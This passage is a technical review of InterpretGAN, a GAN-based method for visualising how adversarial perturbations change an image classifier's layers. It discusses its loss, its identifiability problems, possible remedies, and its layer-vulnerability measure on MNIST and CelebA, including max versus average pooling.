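| CelebFaces, fully connected layers | One fully connected layer |

If the face classifier takes pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and each of its blocks ends with its own pooling layer, the additional pooling steps reduce every block's output to a 4 by 4 grid, the resolution at which the generator starts. Average pooling replaces small squares of a feature map with their means, which normally halves its width and height. Block 1 would therefore output a 64 by 64 grid, which four more pooling steps would reduce to 4 by 4.

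Such a grid with 512 feature maps holds 8,192 numbers, a sixth of the 49,152 values in the photograph. So even the explanation image for the first block comes from a greatly reduced version of the layer's output. Faint static such as an adversarial perturbation would probably not be preserved pixel by pixel.

Zheng and colleagues write their objective with the logarithmic loss of the original GAN, whereas Karras and colleagues mainly used a Wasserstein loss, in which the discriminator gives each image an unbounded score instead of a probability. It isn't clear which loss Zheng and colleagues used to train InterpretGAN, and the choice affects what $\lambda = 1$ means. With the logarithmic loss, both parts of the objective are in nats, and Chen and colleagues found a weight of 1 sufficient for codes with a fixed set of values. A Wasserstein score has no natural scale, so the same weight could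 make the interpretability term count for much more or much less.

### Four faces and two generators

The objective does not require the explanation image to resemble the photograph. In a collection of only four faces, the classifier might give $f(x) = (0.9, 0.1)$ for both Anna and Beth, and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for both Carl and Dan. A generator that reproduces each face perfectly then satisfies the objective no better than one that swaps Anna with Beth and Carl with Dan.

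The discriminator receives one image at a time, without information about which photograph it came from. Both generators produce each of the four faces a quarter of the time, which matches their frequency in the collection. The best discriminator therefore outputs ½ for every image, and $V$ takes its lowest possible value, $-\ln 4 = -1.386$. The interpretability term is also the same for both generators, because Beth's face gets the same output as Anna's. The table adds two worse generators for comparison. The generator is trained to make the value in the last column as low as possible.

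| What the generator draws | $V$ | $L_I$ | $V - L_I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every face unchanged | −1.386 | 0.368 | −1.754 |
| The other face of the same class | −1.386 | 0.368 | −1.754 |
| Anna for both women, Carl for both men | −0.955 | 0.368 | −1.323 |
| A man for each woman and a woman for each man | −1.386 | −1.390 | about 0 |

The objective rewards variety and the right class, but within a class it is indifferent to who is who.

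The argument also holds for larger numbers of faces. Suppose a generator does as well as possible on both terms, so that its images have the same distribution as the photographs and the classifier's output never changes. The explanation images for all photographs that the classifier rates 90% likely to be female then have the same distribution as those photographs, but the objective doesn't determine which image goes with which photograph.

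The same problem is well known in image translation, where a network learns from two unmatched collections to turn one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) points out that a large enough network can satisfy the discriminator by mapping its inputs to any random permutation of the target images. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reshuffling more generally as a map $m$ that moves individual inputs but leaves their distribution unchanged. If $g$ is the desired translation, applying $m$ and then $g$ matches the target distribution just as well as $g$ alone. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, one such map is the reflection $m(x) = 2\mu - x$, and under mild conditions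 every continuous distribution has such maps.

They illustrate the effect with handwritten digits that a network should rotate. Several existing methods turned a 7 into a different digit. InterpretGAN's classifier would detect that mistake, but it would not detect that a generator had turned a slanted 7 into an upright one if it was equally confident in both.

Labels help because they reduce the number of reshufflings that go unnoticed. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) uses this by matching the two collections separately for each value of an attribute. Its guarantee of a unique translation requires these groups to be "sufficiently diverse", and the face classifier supplies only one attribute with two values. A classifier with many classes would presumably constrain the images more.

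### Hats and invisible patterns

The interpretability term makes the generator include information about the label, which is at most one bit for two classes. It does not reward leaving anything out. The discriminator penalizes omissions, since the generated images should have the same distribution as the photographs. If one photograph in twenty shows a hat, the best generator draws a hat in one image out of twenty. A generator that left out all hats would score worse, even though hats don't matter for gender.

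If the layer still encoded the woman's hat but the generator produced hair in its place, the generator had probably failed to learn which latent representations correspond to a hat.

The objective also does not require an image labelled "male" to look male to a person. It refers only to the classifier's output, and the attacked CelebFaces photograph of a woman shows that this classifier can label a female face "male". Given the latent representation of that photograph, a generator could meet the objective very well by reproducing the photograph itself, which looks real and gets exactly the right output from the classifier. The beard that InterpretGAN draws instead is therefore a result of how the generator works. One likely reason is that learning from clean photographs, through a narrow bottleneck, makes it easier for the generator to change the output with a beard than with a finely tuned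 pattern of static.

### Where the likeness comes from

The explanation images from early layers resemble the photograph even though the loss does not require it, so the cause must be the architecture and the course of training. Feature maps keep the layout of the input, so the top left of the photograph ends up in the top left of $l$. The compression networks for the face classifier's convolutional blocks keep this layout down to the 4 by 4 grid, from which the generator builds its image. For such a network, putting dark hair where $l$ encodes dark hair is a simple rule, while putting Beth's hair where $l$ encodes Anna's would take a complicated one that training in small steps is less likely to find. This explanation is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it by varying the architecture. The layout helps less for MNIST, where the compression networks end in a fully connected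 layer that mixes all positions.

In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), Isola, Zhu and colleagues show that a GAN's generator does not always learn to produce images that match its input. They trained generators to turn maps of street scenes, which mark each region as road, car, building and so on, into photographs. An existing network then labelled the regions of each generated photograph, and they measured the share of pixels whose labels matched the map. For real photographs, the share was 80%. When the discriminator was given only the photograph, as in InterpretGAN, the share was 22%, because the generator had collapsed and produced nearly the same picture for every map. When the discriminator was also given the map, the share rose to 57%.

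The interpretability term keeps InterpretGAN from collapsing to a single image, since one image cannot match the classifier's output for both women and men. It does not prevent a partial collapse, such as one face per class. Progressive GAN offers some further protection. Karras and colleagues give the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, so it can detect a generator that repeats itself. This encourages variety, but again does not determine which face belongs to which photograph.

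The likeness has to break down in the last layers, because the final fully connected layer outputs only one score per class and the generator must draw a whole face from two numbers. Zheng and colleagues attribute the large changes in the images from the fully connected layers to this loss of detail. The generator may also tie hair, skin and background to small differences between the scores, since it has no other way to produce the variety needed to fool the discriminator. A score of 2.1 might go with blond hair and 2.2 with black. A slight shift in $l$ could then change the hair in the explanation image even if the classifier did not use hair at all.

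### Adding a reconstruction loss

The simplest remedy is to compare the explanation image with the photograph pixel by pixel, by adding

$$\lambda_{pix}\, \mathbb{E}_x \|G(l) - x\|_1$$

to the loss. For the four faces this term is zero if each face stays the same and positive if the generator swaps them, so even a small weight breaks the tie.

InterpretGAN's training could have included the comparison, because each $l$ comes from a known photograph and every training image therefore supplies a matched pair. In image translation, such pairs are often hard to get, and much of the theory is about how few are enough. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single pair is enough if each part of the input influences only certain parts of the output in a suitable pattern. In practice, they find that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for pictures of 128 by 128 pixels.

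A pixel loss would turn the method back into a reconstruction, which blurs any details the layer doesn't determine and tends to hide the effect of an attack. The absolute differences in the formula blur less than squared ones, and a discriminator sharpens the result further. In the street-scene experiment, Isola and colleagues got 42% agreement with the pixel loss alone and 64% after adding the discriminator that saw only the photograph.

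However, a sharp image can show the wrong objects. When Dosovitskiy and Brox combined a pixel loss with a discriminator on the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, the images became sharp, but the objects in them were not those in the original photographs. Any natural-looking picture that roughly agrees with the blurry average satisfies these two losses. Their discriminator received the layer's features along with the image, but this apparently did not prevent the error.

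### Matching features instead of pixels

A feature-matching loss puts the explanation image through the classifier again and compares latent representations:

$$\lambda_{feat}\, \mathbb{E}_x \|f_{pre}(G(l)) - l\|_2^2$$

This penalises swapping Anna and Beth if the layer distinguishes them. If the layer does not, the generator can still draw either, which is correct because the layer has discarded the difference between them.

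The loss resembles the cycle-consistency loss of Zhu and colleagues, who train a second network to translate each picture back and penalise any difference from the original. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves that exact solutions of the cycle-consistent problem can still be reshuffled in the same way. If the forward network swaps two faces, the backward network can learn to swap them back, and the loss is zero. InterpretGAN instead maps each image back with $f_{pre}$, a fixed part of the classifier, which cannot learn to undo a swap.

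*ALICE* (2017) helps explain why the fixed comparison matters. It shows that cycle consistency puts an upper limit on the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about an input that remains once one knows its encoded version. A consistent swap leaves no such uncertainty, since one can always reverse it. For the same reason, mutual information alone did not penalize the generator that exchanged women and men.

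For the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox report that a generator trained only with a pixel loss had an error of 46% in the image and 79% in the layer's features, again relative to the average distance between two photographs. Training with feature, pixel and adversarial losses together raised the image error to 55% and lowered the feature error to 48%. The second generator is better for studying the classifier because its pictures match the layer's features more closely, even though they match the photograph less closely.

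The drawback is greater for an adversarial example. In early layers $l$ still contains most of the scene, so matching it comes close to reconstructing the image, and the clean and attacked rows may again look alike. One could instead compare the two images at a late layer, whichever layer $l$ comes from. That would favour the features that the classifier still carries shortly before its decision, although late layers can also retain colour and position. Zheng and colleagues report no runs with either version, so it is unknown whether the beard and the black hair would still appear with the additional loss.

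*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, a later GAN for explaining classifiers, which combines the two aims. Like InterpretGAN, it penalises the KL divergence between the classifier's outputs on the generated and the original image, but it also adds reconstruction losses. One of these compares the vectors that a trained encoder computes from the two images. With such a loss, the generator could no longer substitute Beth for Anna. StylEx has a different purpose from InterpretGAN, since it is meant to find visible attributes that affect the classifier's decision and does not go through the classifier's layers.

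## Passing adversarial examples through the generators and reading the results

InterpretGAN trains its generators only on clean images. They first receive adversarial examples during the comparison, so their training doesn't depend on how an attack affects a layer.

### Running the comparison

The attack ignores the generators, so whatever happens to the explanation images is a side effect of changing the label. For each layer $i$, one then produces two images with the same generator:

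$$\hat{x}_i = G_i(f_{pre_i}(x)), \qquad \hat{x}_i^{adv} = G_i(f_{pre_i}(x+\delta))$$

The comparison should be between these two images. Comparing $\hat{x}_i^{adv}$ with the photograph would be misleading, because the generator changes even clean photographs. The hat that turns into hair and the microphone that vanishes both come from clean photographs. A missing object in the attacked row therefore means little unless it is still present in the clean row at the same layer. Comparing neighbouring layers within one row is also risky, because each layer's generator is trained separately. The attack is not what darkens the hair between blocks 3 and 4 if the same change appears in the clean row.

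Zheng and colleagues do not include a third row made from the photograph plus random noise within the same limit. Such a row would show how strongly the generators react to any slight disturbance.

Zheng and colleagues attacked two classifiers that had no adversarial training. Their attacks were untargeted, so they raised the loss for the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, they used 20 steps of PGD to change each pixel by at most 2/255 for the face classifier, and 40 steps to change each pixel by at most 0.3 for the MNIST classifier. The limit for digits is 38 times the limit for faces, so the changes to the digits are easy to see. The digits remain readable because white strokes keep at least 0.7 of full brightness and the black background stays at or below 0.3.

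### Attacked digits

In one example, an attacked 0 becomes a 6 over successive layers, and the 6 keeps most of the original strokes. In another, a 7 bends into a 3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the perturbation changes only pixel values in the input but also moves strokes in the latent representations. Strokes could not move in the input because the perturbation limit of 0.3 is too small to erase a stroke in one place and redraw it in another.

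They also counted which wrong labels the attacked digits received. With no preference among the nine wrong labels, each would make up 11.1% of the errors for a digit. The actual shares are far from equal:

| True digit | Most common wrong label | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (39.3%) | 2 (22.8%) |
| 1 | 7 (33.0%) | 4 (23.7%) |
| 2 | 7 (26.0%) | 3 (25.0%) |
| 3 | 5 (77.0%) | 7 (8.4%) |
| 4 | 9 (53.5%) | 8 (10.5%) |
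| 5 | 9 (39.1%) | 3 (38.6%) |
| 6 | 5 (65.8%) | 0 (13.8%) |
| 7 | 3 (39.3%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| 8 | 3 (38.0%) | 5 (24.1%) |
| 9 | 4 (47.5%) | 8 (19.2%) |

(For 7 to 3, the text of the paper gives 39.5% and its figure 39.3%.)

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attack can form the new digit more easily by moving existing strokes than by changing pixel values alone. This fits the 3s, most of which become 5s, since moving the upper right stroke to the left is enough. The 6s fit less well, because turning a 6 into a 5 means opening its loop, which removes part of a stroke rather than moving it.

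A simpler explanation is that the attack pushes each digit into the class that is already most similar to it according to the classifier. A 3 and a 5 share strokes, so they also look alike. The results do not clearly support either explanation. Many people would say that a 7 looks more like a 1 than like a 3, yet only 12.5% of the attacked 7s become 1s. 3s also become 5s twice as often as 5s become 3s, which seems odd if only similarity matters. But similarity could still explain this difference, because a 5 is also close to a 9, whereas a 3 is close only to a 5.

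Similarity between classes matters on ImageNet. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used seven networks, making adversarial examples with one and testing them on others. In 71% of the successful cases, the wrong label was among the tested network's top five, out of 1,000, for the clean photograph. Of the attacked photographs of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% received the label of another class in the same group. That group has 130 classes, so labels chosen at random would fall within it about 13% of the time. However, these attacks transfer between networks, and a direct attack like the one on MNIST may behave differently.

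Three experiments would help to separate the two explanations for digits, and none of them needs a generator.

1. Record the classifier's second choice for every clean digit. If the attacked digit usually receives that label, similarity as the classifier measures it explains most of the table.
2. For each pair of digits, calculate how far one would have to move the ink to turn one into the other, and how much one would have to change the pixel values with the ink left in place. If attacks reuse strokes, the distance should predict the wrong labels better, even after accounting for the classifier's second choices.
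3. Retrain the classifier from different random starting weights and repeat the attack. The digits' strokes stay the same, so a preference that depends on them should persist. If the 7s now mostly became 9s, the preference for 3 would be a peculiarity of the first classifier.

### Attacked faces

In the woman's photograph, the face changes before the hair. In a second attacked photograph, the eyes, lips and make-up change in the shallower layers, and the hair grows longer in convolutional blocks 4 and 5. Zheng and colleagues generalise that attacks tend to change local features, such as the nose, eyes, mouth and beard, in shallower layers, and hair and background in deeper ones.

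A plausible reason for such an order is that each number in an early feature map depends on a small patch of the photograph, while a number in a deep one depends on a large part of it. An early layer could detect stubble, but a long hairstyle extends well beyond a single patch. This explanation does not fully account for the blond hair turning black, since hair colour is visible even in a small patch.

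*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) reports a related pattern in a ResNet, without using a generator. It uses network dissection, which matches individual units to concepts such as a colour, a texture or an object. In shallow layers most matching concepts were colours and textures, while in deep layers most were parts and objects. When an attack changed a photograph's label from "table lamp" to "studio couch", lamp units in a deep layer responded less and sofa units responded more. This supports the idea that an attack affects different kinds of features at different depths, although it doesn't test the order of beard and hair.

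### Whether the change is gradual

Zheng and colleagues report that, for both classifiers, explanation images come closer to the wrong label as the layers get deeper. They describe this change as gradual, although nearly half of the attacked digits already produce a wrongly labelled explanation image at the first layer. Researchers have also seen gradual change with other kinds of generator.

One can also directly measure the distance between the latent representations of the clean and attacked inputs. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) did so for three attacks, using two distance measures, and the average distance mostly grew with depth. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) labelled each attacked input by its nearest neighbours at a given layer. These labels became less accurate with depth, and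 in deep layers the attacked inputs lay among images of the wrong class.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) qualifies this. It compares an attack's effect on each layer with that of a harmless change to the image, and finds that the attack's extra effect can be concentrated at a few layer transitions. Both results can be true, because a distance that jumps at two or three layers still grows with depth, and an average over many images will look smoother than any one of them if the jumps occur at different layers. The woman's beard may be such a jump. A few large jumps would suggest a few layers to work on when repairing a classifier.

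### Heatmaps of the same images

The five heatmap methods that Zheng and colleagues tried showed no comparable progress towards the wrong label, partly because each method explains only the final output and so produces a single map per image, not a series across layers.

Others have also found heatmaps uninformative about a change of label. *CASE* (2025) shows that Grad-CAM and similar methods often highlight nearly the same regions of an image for different labels. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) shows saliency maps for a clean photograph of a red-winged blackbird and for an attacked one that the classifier mislabels, and the two maps look quite similar.

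But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, found a clear difference between heatmaps of clean and attacked images. Their method sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the probability $f_c$ of the chosen label $c$ falls:

$$\phi(x)_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$, so this is occlusion with a one-pixel square. Yang and colleagues found that the scores $\phi(x)_i$ were more spread out after an attack, as measured by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They could see the difference by eye in small colour photographs, and a threshold on the spread detected many attacks. *SoK* (2022) likewise shows visibly different heatmaps for a picture of a bird before and after an attack that made the classifier label it a cat, and it uses the spread of the scores to detect attacked MNIST digits.

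The disagreement may come from the attacks. Yang and colleagues found that the spread was a poor guide when the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label. PGD with a fixed number of steps keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so Zheng and colleagues may have been looking at such cases. For these attacks, Yang and colleagues added heatmaps for single units in the middle layers, which made detection work again. Heatmaps can reveal at different depths that something is wrong with an image, but they don't depict a feature such as a beard.

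### Images from the fully connected layers

The explanation images from the fully connected layers differ most from the input, even without an attack. These layers lose detail and also discard the layout. Each number in them is a weighted sum over all places in the photograph, so the generator has to learn to work out where the hair goes from the combination of numbers.

The last layer outputs only two scores, so an attacked photograph of a woman and a clean photograph of a man can produce nearly the same output. The generator will then draw nearly the same man for both. His black hair is very weak evidence about the attack, because most of his appearance comes from what the generator learned about men in general. Changes in the images generated from the convolutional blocks are better evidence, provided that they don't also appear in the image generated from the clean photograph at the same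 block.

### Counting what changes at each layer

The evidence for the order of eyes, beard and hair consists of pictures. Zheng and colleagues chose the examples in the main text and added randomly selected test images, with their attacked versions, in an appendix. The random samples make it less likely that the chosen examples are rare exceptions. But nobody asked independent viewers to rate the images, and the paper does not count how often each feature changed at each layer, so the phrase "tend to be changed in deeper layers" reports the researchers' impression of the pictures.

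A second classifier could do the counting. Research on counterfactual explanations, which are small but meaningful changes to an image that change a classifier's label, already has a suitable measure. In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) use CelebA, which Zheng and colleagues call CelebFaces and which labels each face for 40 attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. They further trained a face-recognition network to predict all 40, then counted how many of its predictions differed between the original face and the changed one. The average count is the Mean Number of Attributes Changed. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) gives a formula for it, in which an attribute counts as present if the network's score is above a threshold, typically 0.5.

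For InterpretGAN, one would compare the clean and the attacked explanation image at each layer and keep the attributes separate. Let $O_a$ be 1 if the second classifier finds attribute $a$ in an image and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ test photographs, the share in which attribute $a$ differs at layer $i$ is

$$c_{i,a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\,O_a(\hat{x}_{n,i}^{adv}) - O_a(\hat{x}_{n,i})\,\right|$$

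Eight layers and 40 attributes give 320 numbers. If Zheng and colleagues are right, the shares for beards and make-up should rise at earlier layers than the share for blond hair. Without the absolute value, the formula also gives the direction of the change. The analysis should then treat images of women and men separately, because beards added to the women would cancel out beards removed from the men. CelebA has no labels for hair length or background, so someone would have to add those.

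A raw count of changed attributes would be misleading because many attributes go together, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out. A method that correctly reveals everything a classifier associates with smiling will change many attributes and score worse than one that edits only the mouth. They therefore propose comparing the correlations among the changes with the correlations in the data. On the count for smiling, their method did clearly better than an older one, with 3.72 changed attributes against 4.63, but the two were almost level on the new measure, at 2.30 and 2.36.

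The hair in a generated image may come from patterns in the training photographs rather than from the layer being explained. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) used a GAN to edit a CelebA photograph of a man until a gender classifier labelled it female. The edits that moved the classifier furthest added long blond hair, and the paper traces the recurring changes to attributes that mostly occur together on women in the training photographs. An InterpretGAN generator learns from the same collection, so it may receive little more than "male" from a layer and add short dark hair because most men in the collection have it.

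Suppose that in a collection of faces, 40% of the men and none of the women have beards, while 5% of the men and 30% of the women have blond hair. If an attack merely made the generator draw typical men instead of typical women, the share of faces with beards would rise by 40 percentage points and the share with blond hair would fall by 25. If only half of the faces changed, both shifts would halve and their ratio would stay the same. A layer at which beards rise by 20 points while blond hair does not fall would therefore be good evidence that the attack affects the beard before the hair. If the two shifts kept the same ratio at every layer, the reported order would probably be an accident of the chosen pictures.

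Gulshad and colleagues come close to such a count without generating any images. They learned a linear map from a ResNet's features to attributes such as "red belly", using 200 species of bird. A weak attack lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 81% to 31%, and the predicted attributes moved towards those of the wrong species. For a painted bunting, which has a blue head and red belly, the map predicted a white head and white belly, like those of the herring gull that the classifier took it for. But the map learns from one list of attributes per species. When features move towards "herring gull", it will therefore tend to predict all the gull's attributes, whether or not the network represents a white belly separately. The second classifier for faces avoids this problem because each photograph in CelebA has its own labels.

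*The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) looks for recurring patterns in a layer's output, which it calls concepts, and counts how many change under attack. The attack with the smallest perturbations caused the fewest changes in every network tested. Such a count could show whether a layer's content really changes where the explanation images do. It needs no attribute labels, but someone still has to look at the patterns and decide what they represent.

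The second classifier would need checking too, since it learned from photographs and might misjudge generated faces. In a small study in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), twenty people judged whether the main attribute was present in counterfactuals made from 160 CelebA photographs, partly to test how well an attribute classifier worked. A similar study for InterpretGAN could show viewers the clean and attacked explanation images in random order, without telling them the layer or which image came from the attack, and ask them to name any differences.

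## Measuring how much each layer adds to the error

Zheng and colleagues also put a number on each layer's part in a wrong label. They pass attacked images through the generators, feed every explanation image back into the classifier and record how often the label is right. For layer $i$ this accuracy is

$$Acc_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x^*,\,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x}_i) = y\}\right], \qquad \hat{x}_i = G_i(f_{pre_i}(x^*))$$

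Here $x^*$ is an attacked image and $y$ its true label. The term in brackets is 1 if the classifier labels the explanation image correctly and 0 otherwise. The layer vulnerability is the drop in accuracy from the layer before:

$$Vul_1 = 1 - Acc_1, \qquad Vul_i = Acc_{i-1} - Acc_i \quad (i > 1)$$

If the classifier gets 60% of the explanation images right at one layer and 45% at the next, the later layer has a vulnerability of 15 percentage points.

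The reasoning is that a natural-looking image should no longer contain the faint pattern of the perturbation. The perturbation's effects on the first $i$ layers are already part of $l$ and can appear in the image, for instance as a new stroke, but any effects it would have had only in later layers disappear along with the pattern. If the classifier still mislabels the image, the cause should lie in the first $i$ layers.

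### Results for two MNIST classifiers

Zheng and colleagues calculated these values for two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They again used a PGD attack with 40 steps and a limit of 0.3 per pixel.

| Layer | $Acc_i$, ordinary training | $Vul_i$ (points) | $Acc_i$, adversarial training | $Vul_i$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 52.6% | 47.4 | 95.1% | 4.9 |
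| Convolutional layer 2 | 26.3% | 26.3 | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 21.6% | 4.7 | 93.9% | 0.1 |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 9.9% | 11.7 | 92.6% | 1.3 |
| Fully connected layer 1 | 4.3% | 5.6 | 90.1% | 2.5 |
| Fully connected layer 2 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 90.0% | 0.1 |
| Fully connected layer 3 | 3.5% | −0.5 | 89.5% | 0.5 |

The vulnerabilities add up to the error at the last layer, because every accuracy in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

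$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} Vul_i = (1 - Acc_1) + (Acc_1 - Acc_2) + \dots + (Acc_6 - Acc_7) = 1 - Acc_7$$

The sum is 96.5 points for ordinary training and 10.5 for adversarial training. It measures the error on explanation images, which may differ from the classifier's error on the attacked digits. For adversarial training the two seem to be close, since Zheng and colleagues directly tested a network of the same kind and it labelled 89.33% of the attacked digits correctly, an error of 10.67%.

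They identify convolutional layers 1, 2 and 4 and the first fully connected layer as the most vulnerable. These four have the highest values in both classifiers, though some of the margins are small. With adversarial training, convolutional layer 2 is only 0.6 points above the last layer, a difference of 60 digits if they used the whole MNIST test set of 10,000.

The first layer accounts for about half of the total error in both classifiers (49% and 47%). The other layers' shares differ more between the two. Convolutional layer 2 contributes 27% of the error with ordinary training and 10% with adversarial training, while the first fully connected layer's share rises from 6% to 24%.

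### Does a natural-looking image lose the perturbation?

The measure assumes that the perturbation can be divided into a part that acts on the early layers and a part that acts on the later ones, but PGD does not divide it this way. PGD raises the loss of the whole classifier, and once the attacked digit has passed through the first layer, $l$ contains all the information the remaining layers use to produce the wrong label.

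This conflicts with the interpretability term, which ties each explanation image to the classifier's output. If the generator also matched the classifier's output on attacked digits, it would produce wrongly labelled images at every layer, and the accuracy at each layer would equal the classifier's accuracy under attack. With the figures for ordinary training, the first layer would have a vulnerability of about 96.5 points and the other six would have none.

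The measured accuracies fall gradually because the generators do not achieve this. They were trained on clean digits, and a generator for an early layer apparently treats much of the perturbation as noise and still draws the original digit. $Acc_i$ therefore depends on how far the attack has moved $l$ towards something that the generator draws as another digit, and a different generator could give a different result. For example, a narrower compression network might filter out more of the perturbation at layer 1 and raise $Acc_1$ from 52.6% to, say, 70%. This would shift 17.4 points of vulnerability to later layers, even though the classifier is the same.

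The pattern may also survive in some images, since an image can look natural and still contain the perturbation, as the attacked photograph of the woman does. One could check the digits by giving the explanation images to the adversarially trained classifier, which resists most perturbations of this kind. If it also labels the image from an attacked 0 as a 6, the image very probably shows a 6. If it labels the image as a 0, the image probably still carries a pattern that affects only the first classifier.

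### Generator errors and the missing baseline

Every mistake a generator makes is also counted as the layer's error. Suppose the generator for layer 2 draws one digit in fifty so badly that the classifier mislabels it regardless of the attack. $Acc_2$ is then 2 points too low, which makes $Vul_2$ 2 points too high and $Vul_3$ 2 points too low, because each accuracy is used to compute two neighbouring values.

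The negative value at the last layer is a sign of such errors. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the generators, whose images only approximate the distribution of real digits, rather than to the layer repairing some of the damage done by the attack. Errors of half a point would not affect the large values for ordinary training, but three of the seven values for adversarial training are no larger than that.

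The first layer has no layer before it to absorb a generator's mistakes, and $Vul_1$ counts every wrong label as vulnerability. To correct for this, one would need the accuracy on explanation images of clean digits, which the paper does not report. With this baseline, written $Acc_i^{clean}$, one could calculate the damage due to the attack and its increase from layer to layer:

$$d_i = Acc_i^{clean} - Acc_i, \qquad Vul_i^{corr} = d_i - d_{i-1}, \qquad d_0 = 0$$

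The next table shows the correction applied to the classifier with ordinary training. The clean accuracies are made up for illustration, and layer 2's is always 98%.

| Assumed clean accuracy at layer 1 | Corrected vulnerability of layer 1 | Corrected vulnerability of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 45.4 | 26.3 |
| 90% | 37.4 | 34.3 |
| 80% | 27.4 | 44.3 |

If the generator for layer 1 gets less than about 88% of clean digits right, layer 2 becomes the most vulnerable layer. The adversarially trained classifier gives some reassurance, because its explanation images reach 95.1% at layer 1 even under attack, so a generator of this design can work well on the first layer. But the ordinarily trained classifier has its own generator, which could be worse.

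Measuring the baseline would take very little work, since the generators already exist and one only has to run clean test digits through them.

### The information-loss hypothesis

Zheng and colleagues suggest that layers are vulnerable when they lose a lot of information. Convolutional layers 2 and 4 include max pooling, which divides each feature map into squares of 2 by 2 values and keeps only the largest value in each, dropping 75% of the values. The first convolutional layer turns an image into feature maps, and the first fully connected layer turns feature maps into a list. Zheng and colleagues think these changes of format also lose a lot of information.

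The explanation is more convincing for pooling than for the change of format. A first convolutional layer usually turns one grey image into many feature maps, so it outputs more numbers than it receives. But the generator for this layer has the deepest compression network of the seven, with three pooling steps, so some of the supposed loss at layer 1 may occur in the generator. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the loss at any layer, which they could have done, for instance, by testing how well a trained decoder recovers the digit.

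For max pooling, they measured how often the position of the largest value changes under attack. It changed in 40.9% of the squares in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. They conclude that the attack makes these layers drop features that mattered for the right label. With ordinary training, the layer containing the first pooling step is also more vulnerable than the one containing the second, which fits this account.

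But the position of the maximum can change with little change in the output. If the two largest values in a square are 0.50 and 0.49, and the attack raises the second to 0.51, the position changes but the output rises by only 0.01. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where the four values in a square are often nearly equal, so almost any disturbance there would move the maximum. The percentages would be more informative alongside the same count for random noise, or if they covered only squares whose output changed substantially.

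### Replacing max pooling with average pooling

Zheng and colleagues expected average pooling to retain more information because all four values in a square affect the output. It still reduces four numbers to one, so it also loses a lot, such as where in the square the bright value was. They retrained the MNIST classifier with average pooling and ran a similar comparison on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using VGG16 and a Wide ResNet. All the networks had adversarial training. The CIFAR10 attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

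| Network | Attack | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | FGSM | 95.62% | 95.72% |
| MNIST classifier | PGD, 40 steps | 89.33% | 91.56% |
| MNIST classifier | PGD, 100 steps | 81.98% | 87.48% |
| VGG16 | PGD, 20 steps | 46.97% | 48.25% |
| VGG16 | PGD, 100 steps | 45.69% | 47.09% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD, 20 steps | 53.08% | 54.68% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD, 100 steps | 51.65% | 52.59% |

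Average pooling did better in every comparison, including those with two further attacks on the CIFAR10 networks and a PGD variant on all three. The gain was 5.5 points for digits under the longest attack, but about 1 to 2 points on CIFAR10. Zheng and colleagues give one figure per network and don't report how much results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gains is due to chance.

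Accuracy can differ widely between training runs. The networks were trained with ATTA, a fast form of adversarial training that starts each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ATTA and has the same lead author, reports 96.10% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack for an MNIST classifier with the same number of layers. The max-pooling classifier reached only 89.33% with the same version of ATTA and the same limit on the attack. This 6.8-point gap is three times the gain from average pooling under that attack. The later experiments used digits enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels, which may explain part of the gap.

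The earlier paper reports 54.50% accuracy under 20-step PGD for the standard Wide ResNet, almost the same as the average-pooling row. The standard network shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, which move the filter two places at a time, and has a single average-pooling layer at the end. The max-pooling network is therefore probably the modified one. If so, the experiment shows that switching this layer to max pooling lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, and someone using the standard network has nothing to gain because it already uses average pooling.

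### Does the pooling result support the measure?

The diagnosis led Zheng and colleagues to look at pooling, and changing the pooling helped. This is weak evidence for the measure, because average pooling could be more robust even if the measured layer vulnerabilities were wrong.

An earlier paper had in fact reached the same result by another route. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) starts from the gradient of the loss. For small $\varepsilon$, an attack that changes each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about

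$$\varepsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

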